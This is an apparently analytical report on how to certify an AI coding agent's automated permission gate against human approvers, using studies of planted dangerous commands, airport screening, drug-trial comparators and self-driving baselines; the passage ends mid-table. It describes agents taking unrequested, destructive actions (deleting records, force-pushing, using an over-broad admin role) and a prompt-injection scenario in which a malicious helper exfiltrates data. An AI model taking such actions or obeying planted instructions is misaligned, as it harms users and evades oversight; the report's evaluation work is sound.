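The share of dangerous requests in the human test can reverse a certification decision. Auto mode missed 17% of real dangerous actions in Anthropic's March test. If people judged commands as Wolfe's participants searched images, they would miss 7% of the dangerous requests when half of all requests were dangerous, which is better than auto mode. They would miss 30% when only 1% were dangerous, which is worse. If about 1% of the requests in auto mode's real traffic are dangerous, the 30% miss rate is the one that applies to the approvers it would replace.

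## Measuring how many dangerous requests people catch

Evaluators can measure a reviewer's miss rate by planting requests they know are dangerous and counting how many the reviewer approves. Approval logs can't provide this rate, because people usually record an approval as a mistake only when the damage is obvious.

### Planted weapons at the airport

Schwaninger and Wales write in *One year later* that the method's basic principles predate airport screening, citing the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 remarks about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported in 2000 that the US Federal Aviation Administration was adding the method to checkpoint X-ray machines.

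Airports use software called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and a message then shows whether the software put the item there.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of data from 728 screeners at a European airport, where software planted images of prohibited items in about 3% of bag scans. They compared screeners' scores on about 1.2 million planted images with results from covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted ones. Those who did well on planted images also tended to do well in covert tests, so the planted-image scores were useful for ranking screeners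 but overstated how well they detected real items. One likely reason is that some planted images look artificial. Planted commands that look out of place in a coding session would inflate approvers' scores in the same way.

Screeners also differ widely in how readily they raise an alarm. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) studied 333 cabin-baggage screeners, with one planted item per 50 bags. On bags without a planted item, the least suspicious screener never raised an alarm, and the most suspicious raised one 19% of the time. For checked luggage, the software could insert whole stored bags, half of them harmless, to measure false alarms directly. An evaluator can do the same with permission prompts.

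Threat image projection changes the performance it measures, as airports intend. Planted items make threats less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, and instant feedback trains screeners. A certifier who copied both features would measure people with far more practice at spotting dangers than ordinary approvers get.

### One dangerous command per session

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

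Of the 1,053 commands, testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

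If the user and the gate had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, together they would have blocked 943 of the dangerous ones (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the gate alone. To catch those six extra commands, the user would have had to answer every prompt, and would also have blocked some safe commands.

These testers were worse at catching the commands that the gate missed, which is where a second reviewer is most useful. They blocked 15% of the commands that the gate blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their decisions had been unrelated to the gate's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. Those commands were apparently harder for people to catch as well. A person might catch more of what the gate misses when the danger depends on something only they know, such as which database holds the customers' records.

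The gap between the testers and the gate is far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how well these sessions represent real approvals. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have assumed a test environment was safe. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual. The study can't show which effect was stronger.

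Anthropic reported no false-block rates for this test, so a certifier can't apply the no-skill check to auto mode or the testers. Auto mode blocks 89% of dangerous commands, so it would pass even if it blocked half of the safe ones. The missing rates matter more for the testers, whose catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. Claude Code users reject about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers rejected safe prompts at a similar rate, then late in a session they were barely better than people rejecting prompts at random.

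The fall from 17% to 5% also needs caution, because each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who would have missed more from the start. Anthropic doesn't state how it chose when to show the planted command.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which is some protection, but Anthropic does not list the commands or say who chose them. If the commands resembled the ones the gate's developers had in mind when they built it, the test would favour the gate.

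Anthropic also studied sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic recommends. The comparison also gives no miss rate, because it doesn't count the dangerous actions people stopped.

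### Seven actions nobody asked for

Yan tested people who don't work in software and got a very different result. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had requested, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. Each prompt described the action in plain language, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35".

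Of the 113 participants whose data Yan analysed, 34 decided for themselves whether to allow each action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and about 6% of the necessary actions, so they easily pass the no-skill check.

For another 44 participants, an AI model sorted the actions first. It let eight run and escalated ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Participants stopped only 53.9% of the overreach actions and approved the rest. If the model had blocked all ten escalated actions itself, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions: booking the ride and deleting a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary.

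The remaining 35 participants set standing rules in advance. The table covers the first two groups.

| Overreach action | Blocked by people approving every action | Blocked by people after the model escalated it |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 16% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 65% | 64% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 59% |
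| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% | 70% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 68% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 57% |

The phone call lowers the average considerably. Without it, the people asked to approve every action would have blocked 68%. Some of the "misses" were probably choices, since confirming a flight is presumptuous but hardly dangerous, and someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. Other misses are harder to explain that way. In the group with standing rules, participants approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, though they may have changed their minds when they saw the specific case.

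Yan registered the main outcomes and the rules for excluding participants before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. But the setting was artificial. The session took about 11 minutes, and nobody could lose money or files.

### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

The two experiments measured people in very different situations.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved every action |
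|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or overreaching requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Length of session | More than 50 prompts for some | 18 prompts |
| Wording | A command | A plain sentence |
| Severity | "Clearly dangerous" | Mostly minor |
| People | Professional testers | People outside the software industry |
| Main task | Coding | Supervising the assistant |

Because all of these differ at once, the two results can't show which ones matter. Other evidence helps with some of them.

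Session length probably explains only a small part of the gap. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught about 17%, more than 40 percentage points below Yan's participants. Other evidence also suggests that people become less careful as they go on. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation-security research, describes a study in which busy airport screeners began to miss more planted items after ten minutes. Detection initially fell by only about 2%, but the decline sped up as the shift went on.

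There is better evidence on the content of the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty volunteers used each version of the prompt. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. An ordinary prompt would not reveal the problem.

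| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Safe requests blocked | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

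Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from presenting the same facts more clearly could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory. Still, a plain description of consequences could explain much of the difference between Yan's participants and people looking at a shell command.

Differences in the prompts can't easily explain the whole gap, because even with the barest prompt these volunteers blocked 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The base rate of unsafe requests is an obvious candidate to explain the rest. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, and 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, whereas a tester who answered 50 prompts saw one dangerous command, or 2%. The low-prevalence effect would predict a gap in this direction, but none of the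 three experiments varied the base rate, so this explanation is untested for permission prompts.

The participants' main task may also matter, though this is untested. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, and Hossain's volunteers were there to review requests. Anthropic's testers were coding when the prompts interrupted them, so of the three groups, their situation was the most like that of a developer at work.

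A clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than a lounge pass, but it may not have felt severe to testers working in an environment that wasn't theirs. In Yan's study, where the prompt's form stayed the same, blocking ranged from 12% for the phone call to 79% for the public post, so the action itself evidently makes a large difference. Neither experiment varied severity separately from the action's other features.

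Differences between the people do not easily explain the results either, because one would expect professional testers to judge commands better than the general public. Skill does seem to matter when people check an agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though those groups had only six and seven people respectively. How much participants had used AI agents made no detectable difference. Those who missed a defect were usually confident that the code was right, so asking approvers how sure they feel is a poor substitute for a planted test. None of these studies tested professionals and lay people on the same permission prompts, so this explanation is also untested.

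Anthropic's figure comes from the situation more relevant to a coding agent's gate, even though its false-block rate is missing. Even if the measurement was sound, a certifier might still decide that 13.6% is too low a standard.

### Collecting a sound human baseline

Evaluators often publish human scores without describing the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

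*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. It includes several recommendations from the guidance on human baselines that Wei and colleagues published in 2025. Under the standard, evaluators report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They also report how much time, help and incentive people had, how uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the AI's.

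This guidance needs two changes for an approval gate. McCaslin and colleagues worry that poorly motivated participants will make an AI system look too dangerous by comparison, but with a gate they make the system look too safe, which a developer has less reason to notice. The standard also encourages evaluators to draw out people's best performance, for instance with bonuses. This suits a baseline of attentive experts, but a bonus for catching dangerous commands would distort a baseline of typical approvers, who get no such bonus at work.

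A certifier could collect the baseline for typical approvers as follows.

1. Before the test, write down which approvers, requests and version of the gate the result will cover, and which sessions to exclude. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise advises researchers to fix the model version and state the population and setting to which a result applies.

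2. Recruit people whose approvals the gate would replace, and don't select for awareness of risk. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none.

3. Give participants real work to do, on their own projects if possible, with the product's usual prompts. Get their consent to planted prompts in advance without revealing when one will appear. As in Anthropic's test, change only the displayed text, so that approval does no harm.

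4. Keep dangerous requests about as rare as they are in practice, and place them at random points in the session. This makes individual scores impractical. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 planted images per screener for even a minimally reliable score, and at a base rate of 1% that would mean 10,000 prompts per person. A baseline for the group needs only one or two planted requests from each of many people. With about 1,000 people and one request each, a rate near 14% is accurate to within about two percentage points.

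5. Record every rejection of a safe request, and plant some harmless requests that look alarming. Ask participants afterwards why they approved or rejected the planted ones, because a deliberate choice isn't the same as an oversight.

6. Don't reveal results until the participant has finished. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the rise, but a certifier who gives feedback can no longer tell how people perform without it.

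7. Run the gate on the same requests and publish the paired table, including the safe requests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. For the main comparison, a certifier should instead give each side what it would have in real use, because that is the replacement being certified. A second group of people who see everything the gate receives would show how much of the gate's advantage comes from better information.

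8. Have someone other than the gate's developer choose the planted requests. Then check the result against a smaller covert test, in which an outside team tries to get an agent to propose something dangerous during ordinary work. Airport screeners did worse against real smuggled items than against planted images, and approvers may do worse against real attacks too.

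## Using the typical approver as the baseline

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of several months of testing whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". This standard makes the typical approver the baseline. If "safe" refers to the miss rate, a gate meets the standard when it misses no larger a share of dangerous actions than people do now. In Anthropic's study, paid testers blocked only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands.

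### The case for the standard

A stricter certification rule can do harm by keeping a worse check in place. If a certifier refuses the gate, people go on approving prompts as they do today, and no careful expert takes over. For every 1,000 dangerous commands like those in the study, the testers would let about 864 run and the gate about 110. Suppose the certifier demands a gate that catches 95%, and the vendor needs six months to build one. During those six months, about 750 more of every 1,000 dangerous commands would run than if the gate were in use.

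Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that requiring a person to oversee a government algorithm lets vendors and agencies escape accountability for the harm it does (Green, 2021). He proposes that agencies show empirically that a form of human oversight works before they rely on it. Workload is one reason to doubt that it works. In remarks to the Financial Times about the policing of email accounts, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he pointed out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

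By this reasoning, a certifier shouldn't assume that a permission prompt works as a safeguard just because a human answers it. A certifier who prefers manual approval to a gate needs evidence that manual approval catches dangers. But Green would also make agencies justify the algorithm, and then submit both justifications to public review. Evidence that people approve carelessly therefore isn't enough to justify the gate, which may also be too poor to rely on.

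### When the comparator barely works

Drug regulators have long known that matching a weak comparator proves little. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers compare a new drug with an established one and try to show that the new one isn't worse by more than a set amount. They usually choose this design because giving patients a placebo would be unethical, so the trial doesn't measure what would have happened without treatment. If the established drug had no effect in that trial, an ineffective new drug could match it.

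A trial can rule this out only if it has assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The term comes from guidance agreed by European, Japanese and American regulators, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). Researchers infer assay sensitivity from earlier trials in which the established drug reliably beat a placebo, provided they run the new trial in much the same way.

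For many infections this is easy, because far more patients recover with an effective drug than without one. It is harder for depression, because effective antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. A new drug that matches an old one may therefore have matched a drug that didn't work in that trial. If the old drug fails this way more than occasionally, without a clear explanation, the guidance requires a result showing that the new drug is better.

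For an approval gate, the equivalents of a placebo are no check and random blocking. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers may have done barely better than random blocking, so a gate's matching them at that point would be almost no evidence that it works.

The words "as safe" are therefore the weak part of Anthropic's standard. A gate that lets 86% of dangerous commands through would meet it. If the certifier also allowed the gate to be ten percentage points worse than people, the gate could pass by catching 3.6% of dangerous commands. Drug trials commonly use this kind of allowance.

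The effect of human approvers, like that of antidepressants, also varies widely between studies. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions, over four times the testers' rate for dangerous commands. A certifier can't assume that a catch rate from one study would hold in another, so the people and the gate have to face the same requests in the same test.

### What a clear win settles

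Most of this difficulty disappears if the gate is clearly better than people. In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the FDA explains that a well-run trial showing superiority needs no outside evidence about the comparator. A drug that beats its comparator must have some effect, even if the comparator has none.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the testers' dangerous commands, about 75 percentage points more than the human approvers did (95% confidence interval roughly 73 to 78). The weakness of the human baseline can't explain away a lead that large, so Anthropic's evidence is stronger than its standard required. A certifier who uses the typical approver as a baseline should write "clearly better" into the pass rule, because the next gate might only just match people and still pass under the original wording.

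A win on one measure can hide a loss on another. The 2001 guidance gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs, which can reduce deaths after a heart attack but cause more bleeding strokes. For a gate, the loss could be more false blocks, which Anthropic didn't report for the tester study. In March it measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic, which suggests that auto mode doesn't win by blocking nearly everything, but that figure came from an earlier version and different requests.

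Regulators also recommend trials with three groups, in which patients receive the new drug, the established one or a placebo. The equivalent here would compare the gate with both the typical approver and no check. The no-check group is useful when evaluators count harm, because an agent may refuse a malicious instruction without any gate. It adds nothing to a test that counts only blocked commands, since it blocks none.

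Hossain and colleagues ran such a comparison for a gate that tracks where an agent's data came from. Without the gate, an agent built on a small Llama model carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 runs containing an attack. The gate reduced that number to 6. The agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks with the gate on, 100 of 120 instead of 104.

Anthropic commissioned a larger test from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. The test used 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times, and measured how often the attack succeeded.

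| Agent | No check | With its gate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is a good result for Claude Code as a whole, but it is almost no evidence about auto mode. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so the gate had very little to prevent. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, a 0.09% success rate would mean about two successful attacks. The same attacks were more informative about OpenAI's gate, which cut their success rate by more than two-thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of that gate by the time Anthropic published the figures.

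Trajectory Labs' published results also include no human approvers, so they can't show whether either gate beats the average user. Anthropic wrote that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, but it reported human results for only two of them, the tester study and the comparison of real sessions.

### Whom the average leaves worse off

An average of 13.6% could mean that each tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the danger, or that about one tester in seven read everything carefully while the others read nothing. Anthropic showed each tester only one dangerous command, so its data can't distinguish the two.

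In the second case, the careful readers would be the 143 people who blocked their command. The gate allowed 6 of those 143 commands and blocked 800 that other testers approved. Moving everyone to the gate would prevent far more harm than it caused, but the six new misses would all affect people who had used the prompt as intended. The typical-approver standard doesn't protect those people, because it measures only the total.

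Careful users can keep approving by hand, as Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes, but the way the company changed the default makes this a weaker defense of the typical-approver baseline. Users on the affected plans who had never set a default mode got a notice, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. Manual approval had been the built-in default, so a careful user who was happy with it had no reason to set anything. A certifier could require the software to ask these users to choose a mode instead of notifying them.

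Changing the default also makes the baseline outdated. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. As fewer people approve commands by hand, those who still do will become less typical. A new version of the gate will mostly replace the old one, so comparing the new version with the 2026 approver would no longer show what users gain or lose.

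### How the prompt sets the bar

The drug guidance also warns researchers not to give the comparator at too low a dose, which makes the new drug look better than it is. Similarly, giving human approvers a poor prompt makes the gate look better than it is. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers missed 55.0% of unsafe requests with the barest prompt and 24.2% with the best one. A gate that missed 40% of those requests would outperform the volunteers given the barest prompt but not those given the best one.

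Vendors design both the prompt and the gate. When Anthropic improves its prompts, it raises the standard auto mode must meet, and neglecting their flaws lowers it. A company can neglect its prompts without acting in bad faith, because it has little reason to spend money on prompts it expects a gate to replace. Improvements are still possible. Salerno and colleagues, for example, suggest that prompts could make clear whether the user will be able to recover from an action.

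But better prompts take more effort to read. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best prompt added 17 seconds to the median decision and raised participants' workload ratings from 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 more minutes on them. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so it is unclear whether people would keep reading such prompts after weeks of use. If they stopped, much of the advantage could disappear.

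A certifier can test the objection by adding a second group of typical approvers, who see the best practical prompt an independent designer can produce. Auto mode's 89% is higher than the 75.8% achieved with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, but the requests were different, so the figures don't show which would do better on the same requests. If the gate beat both groups on the same requests, the vendor's control of the prompt would matter little.

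### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study by using real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on one scale for harm, from 0 for a reversible action in the local workspace to 10 for irreversible damage across a company, and on another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

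Serious harm (graded 7 or higher) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This fits the tester result, but several weaknesses in the comparison could exaggerate the gate's advantage.

Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The opposite bias is also possible. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If auto-mode sessions contain more work, each has more opportunities for harm, and auto mode's lower rate of harm per session understates its safety.

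Standing rules also complicate the comparison. In a manual session, a broad allow rule can let a harmful command run without a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends such rules. Part of the gap may therefore come from suspending them. Users would still benefit, but that part of the gap wouldn't show that the classifier judges commands better than a person does.

The restriction to flagged sessions is harder to correct for. The invented figures below show how it could produce Anthropic's percentages even if harm were equally common in both modes.

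| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if the safety systems flagged many harmless auto-mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked command looks suspicious. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions each mode had or how many were flagged, so outsiders can't check. Harm as a share of all sessions would be a much better measure.

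Grading by a model adds another uncertainty, since Anthropic published no check of the grades against human judgement. Random grading errors would affect both modes and would probably narrow the gap between them. A blind spot shared by the grader and the gate would be worse, because the grader might also grade as safe a command that the gate had wrongly classified as safe, which would hide the gate's misses.

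A study would remove most of these problems if it randomly assigned consenting users to a mode and graded a sample of all their sessions without revealing the mode to the graders. Until someone runs such a study, the production figures can support the tester study but can't replace it.

### The dangers that still get through

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded on his blog the day after Anthropic's announcement. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous actions.

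The dangerous actions that the gate still lets through can matter even if it misses far fewer than the average user, because the amount of harm also depends on how many such actions agents propose. In the tester study, people let through 910 commands, nearly eight times as many as the gate's 116. If agents working without prompts proposed eight times as many dangerous actions, about as many would run as when people approved them. The increase so far is probably much smaller, since Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. A certifier should still count harmful actions over time as well as the share that the gate misses.

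Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against this. A typical approver would probably allow the command too, since it looks like routine setup. The gate would then be as safe as the typical approver, but neither would stop the attack.

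His own answer is to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. An agent that can't reach customer records can't leak them, whoever approves its commands. This also challenges the case for the standard, which depends on manual approval being the only alternative to the gate. If a certifier can require limits on access, the gate should be compared with that option as well.

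Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A team can combine sandboxing with an approval gate by keeping production passwords and customer data out of the agent's reach and using the gate for the actions the agent can still take.

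## Using the attentive expert as the baseline

In March 2026, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve each action carefully, and said it was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, Anthropic still advised people to review changes to such infrastructure themselves, although the tester study's results had heavily favoured the gate.

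Anthropic based neither statement on a measurement of careful reviewers. Its 17% miss rate came from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It took those actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or the problem came to light afterwards, and it didn't have careful reviewers judge them. Careful reviewers may not do better than 17%, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers missed 24.2% of unsafe requests even with the most helpful prompt, though they weren't experts and judged different requests. To hold a gate to an expert's standard, a certifier has to define "expert" precisely enough to measure how experts perform.

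### A definition that can be tested

An outsider should be able to check the expert's qualifications. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, needed a definition of a "careful and competent driver" to assess automated lane keeping. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation on self-driving cars, RDW chose a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. For a coding agent's gate, the equivalent might be an engineer whom the organisation already trusts to change the relevant production system without another person's approval.

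The expert used as the baseline needs more than general programming experience. In one incident Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. An approver who doesn't know what that role permits can't spot the mismatch, however long they look.

"Enough time" also needs a number, such as up to five minutes per request with no other work to do. These easy conditions would overstate how well a typical approver performs, but they are appropriate here because the test is meant to measure how well a person can judge when paying full attention.

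The expert should see the exact action, the user's instructions, the earlier steps and the state of the system that the action would change. They should also be able to look things up, such as who owns a job that the agent is about to delete. Whether the gate gets the same information is a separate decision about the test's design.

It is harder to tell the expert what the user intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user, for example, said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the history. The user knows what they meant, but an outside expert has to guess, as the gate does. The definition should therefore either let the expert ask the user or require the expert to treat unclear consent as a refusal.

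The certifier must also choose between one expert and a panel, which medical trials often use. Suppose each expert misses 10% of dangerous requests and blocks 5% of safe ones, and their errors are unrelated.

| Who decides | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 10% | 5% |
| Three experts, by majority | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three experts, any of whom can block | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three experts, who must all agree to block | 27.1% | 0.01% |

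The same three experts could have a miss rate of 0.1% or 27.1% depending on the voting rule, so "a panel of three experts" defines a standard only if the certifier also specifies that rule. Real experts probably overlook some of the same subtle dangers, so a majority vote would probably reduce misses by less than the table suggests.

In a reasonable procedure, the experts decide separately, the majority verdict stands, and the certifier publishes how often the experts disagree. The panel's verdict can't also serve as the reference answer, because the panel would then score perfectly by definition and no gate could beat it.

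### Responsibility and the careful user

One argument for this baseline is that approval carries responsibility. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers in Britain. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message can't escape blame by showing that most people read messages at the wheel. Similarly, an employer who holds an engineer responsible for approving a database deletion expects the engineer to have read the command. If a gate takes over that approval, the employer can reasonably hold it to the same standard, even if engineers usually approve commands carelessly.

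The other argument for this baseline is that people who read carefully shouldn't have to accept a check worse than their own, even if the gate beats the typical approver. The Department for Transport similarly believes that an overall improvement in road safety shouldn't come at the expense of any group of road users.

The comparison with roads isn't exact, because a cyclist can't opt out of sharing the road with automated cars, whereas a careful user can usually switch auto mode off. The argument is therefore stronger when an employer chooses the mode, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

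### Why British law rejected the average driver

Lawmakers have already had to choose a human baseline for self-driving cars. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three: a competent and careful driver, a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the cars would have to beat overall. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the standard. The joint report on the Scottish Law Commission's website records the view that all three were too low. The commissions left the choice to the government.

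The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

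In draft principles published in June 2026, the Department for Transport points out that "average drivers" include skilled people who are not always careful, as well as people who are distracted or drunk. An automated car could therefore match the average while driving worse than a sober, attentive person. The public also seems to prefer the stricter standard. In workshops, people accepted "careful and competent" more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average.

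The Act would allow a higher standard than the careful driver, but the draft doesn't set one. Industry respondents said that nobody had defined such a standard or could measure it. The department decided against one partly because it expected extra requirements to delay the cars and their safety benefits, but it didn't use that delay to justify lowering the standard to the average driver.

The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early deployments would be too small to show whether a car had met it, some police forces' local records are unreliable, and collisions can be counted only after the cars are on the road. The draft instead sets out ten principles for driving behaviour, such as detecting hazards early and adapting to the weather. Driving examiners' methods can test much of this. If a manufacturer compares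 its car with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

The drawback is that the benchmark still lacks a clear definition, as Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues note in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, the study based on those workshops. An examiner can fail a car for reacting late to a hazard, but the draft doesn't specify how late the reaction must be.

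According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the principles before Parliament in 2027. Britain has therefore chosen its human baseline but hasn't finalised how to apply it.

The United Nations made a similar choice in June 2026, when its vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must match or exceed a competent human driver. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the British consultation, published in June, gave early 2027.

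An amendment to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply this driver. They could use a simulated driver, a list of behaviours or both. This flexibility lets each manufacturer help define the driver its product must match, and a certifier should be wary of giving a gate's vendor the same freedom.

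### Turning an ideal driver into numbers

An older and narrower UN rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), does give the ideal driver a reaction time. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. These systems must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation offers two simulated drivers as guidance for judging which collisions are preventable. If another car cuts in from the next lane, the first simulated driver responds as follows.

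1. They notice the danger once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. They take 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. They start braking 0.75 seconds later, if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding.
4. They brake harder over the next 0.6 seconds, until the car is slowing at 0.774g, close to an emergency stop.

If this driver is doing 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by about 6.4 metres before braking begins and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. A collision therefore counts as preventable if the gap was more than about 10 metres when the driver noticed the danger. If the simulated driver took half a second longer to react, the limit would rise to nearly 13 metres, and an automated car that crashed from a 12-metre gap would be excused under the regulation.

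The second simulated driver predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes gently at first, then harder as the danger grows.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both simulated drivers with real people. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, removed the volunteer's braking and let each simulated driver respond instead.

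| | First simulated driver | Second simulated driver |
|---|---|---|
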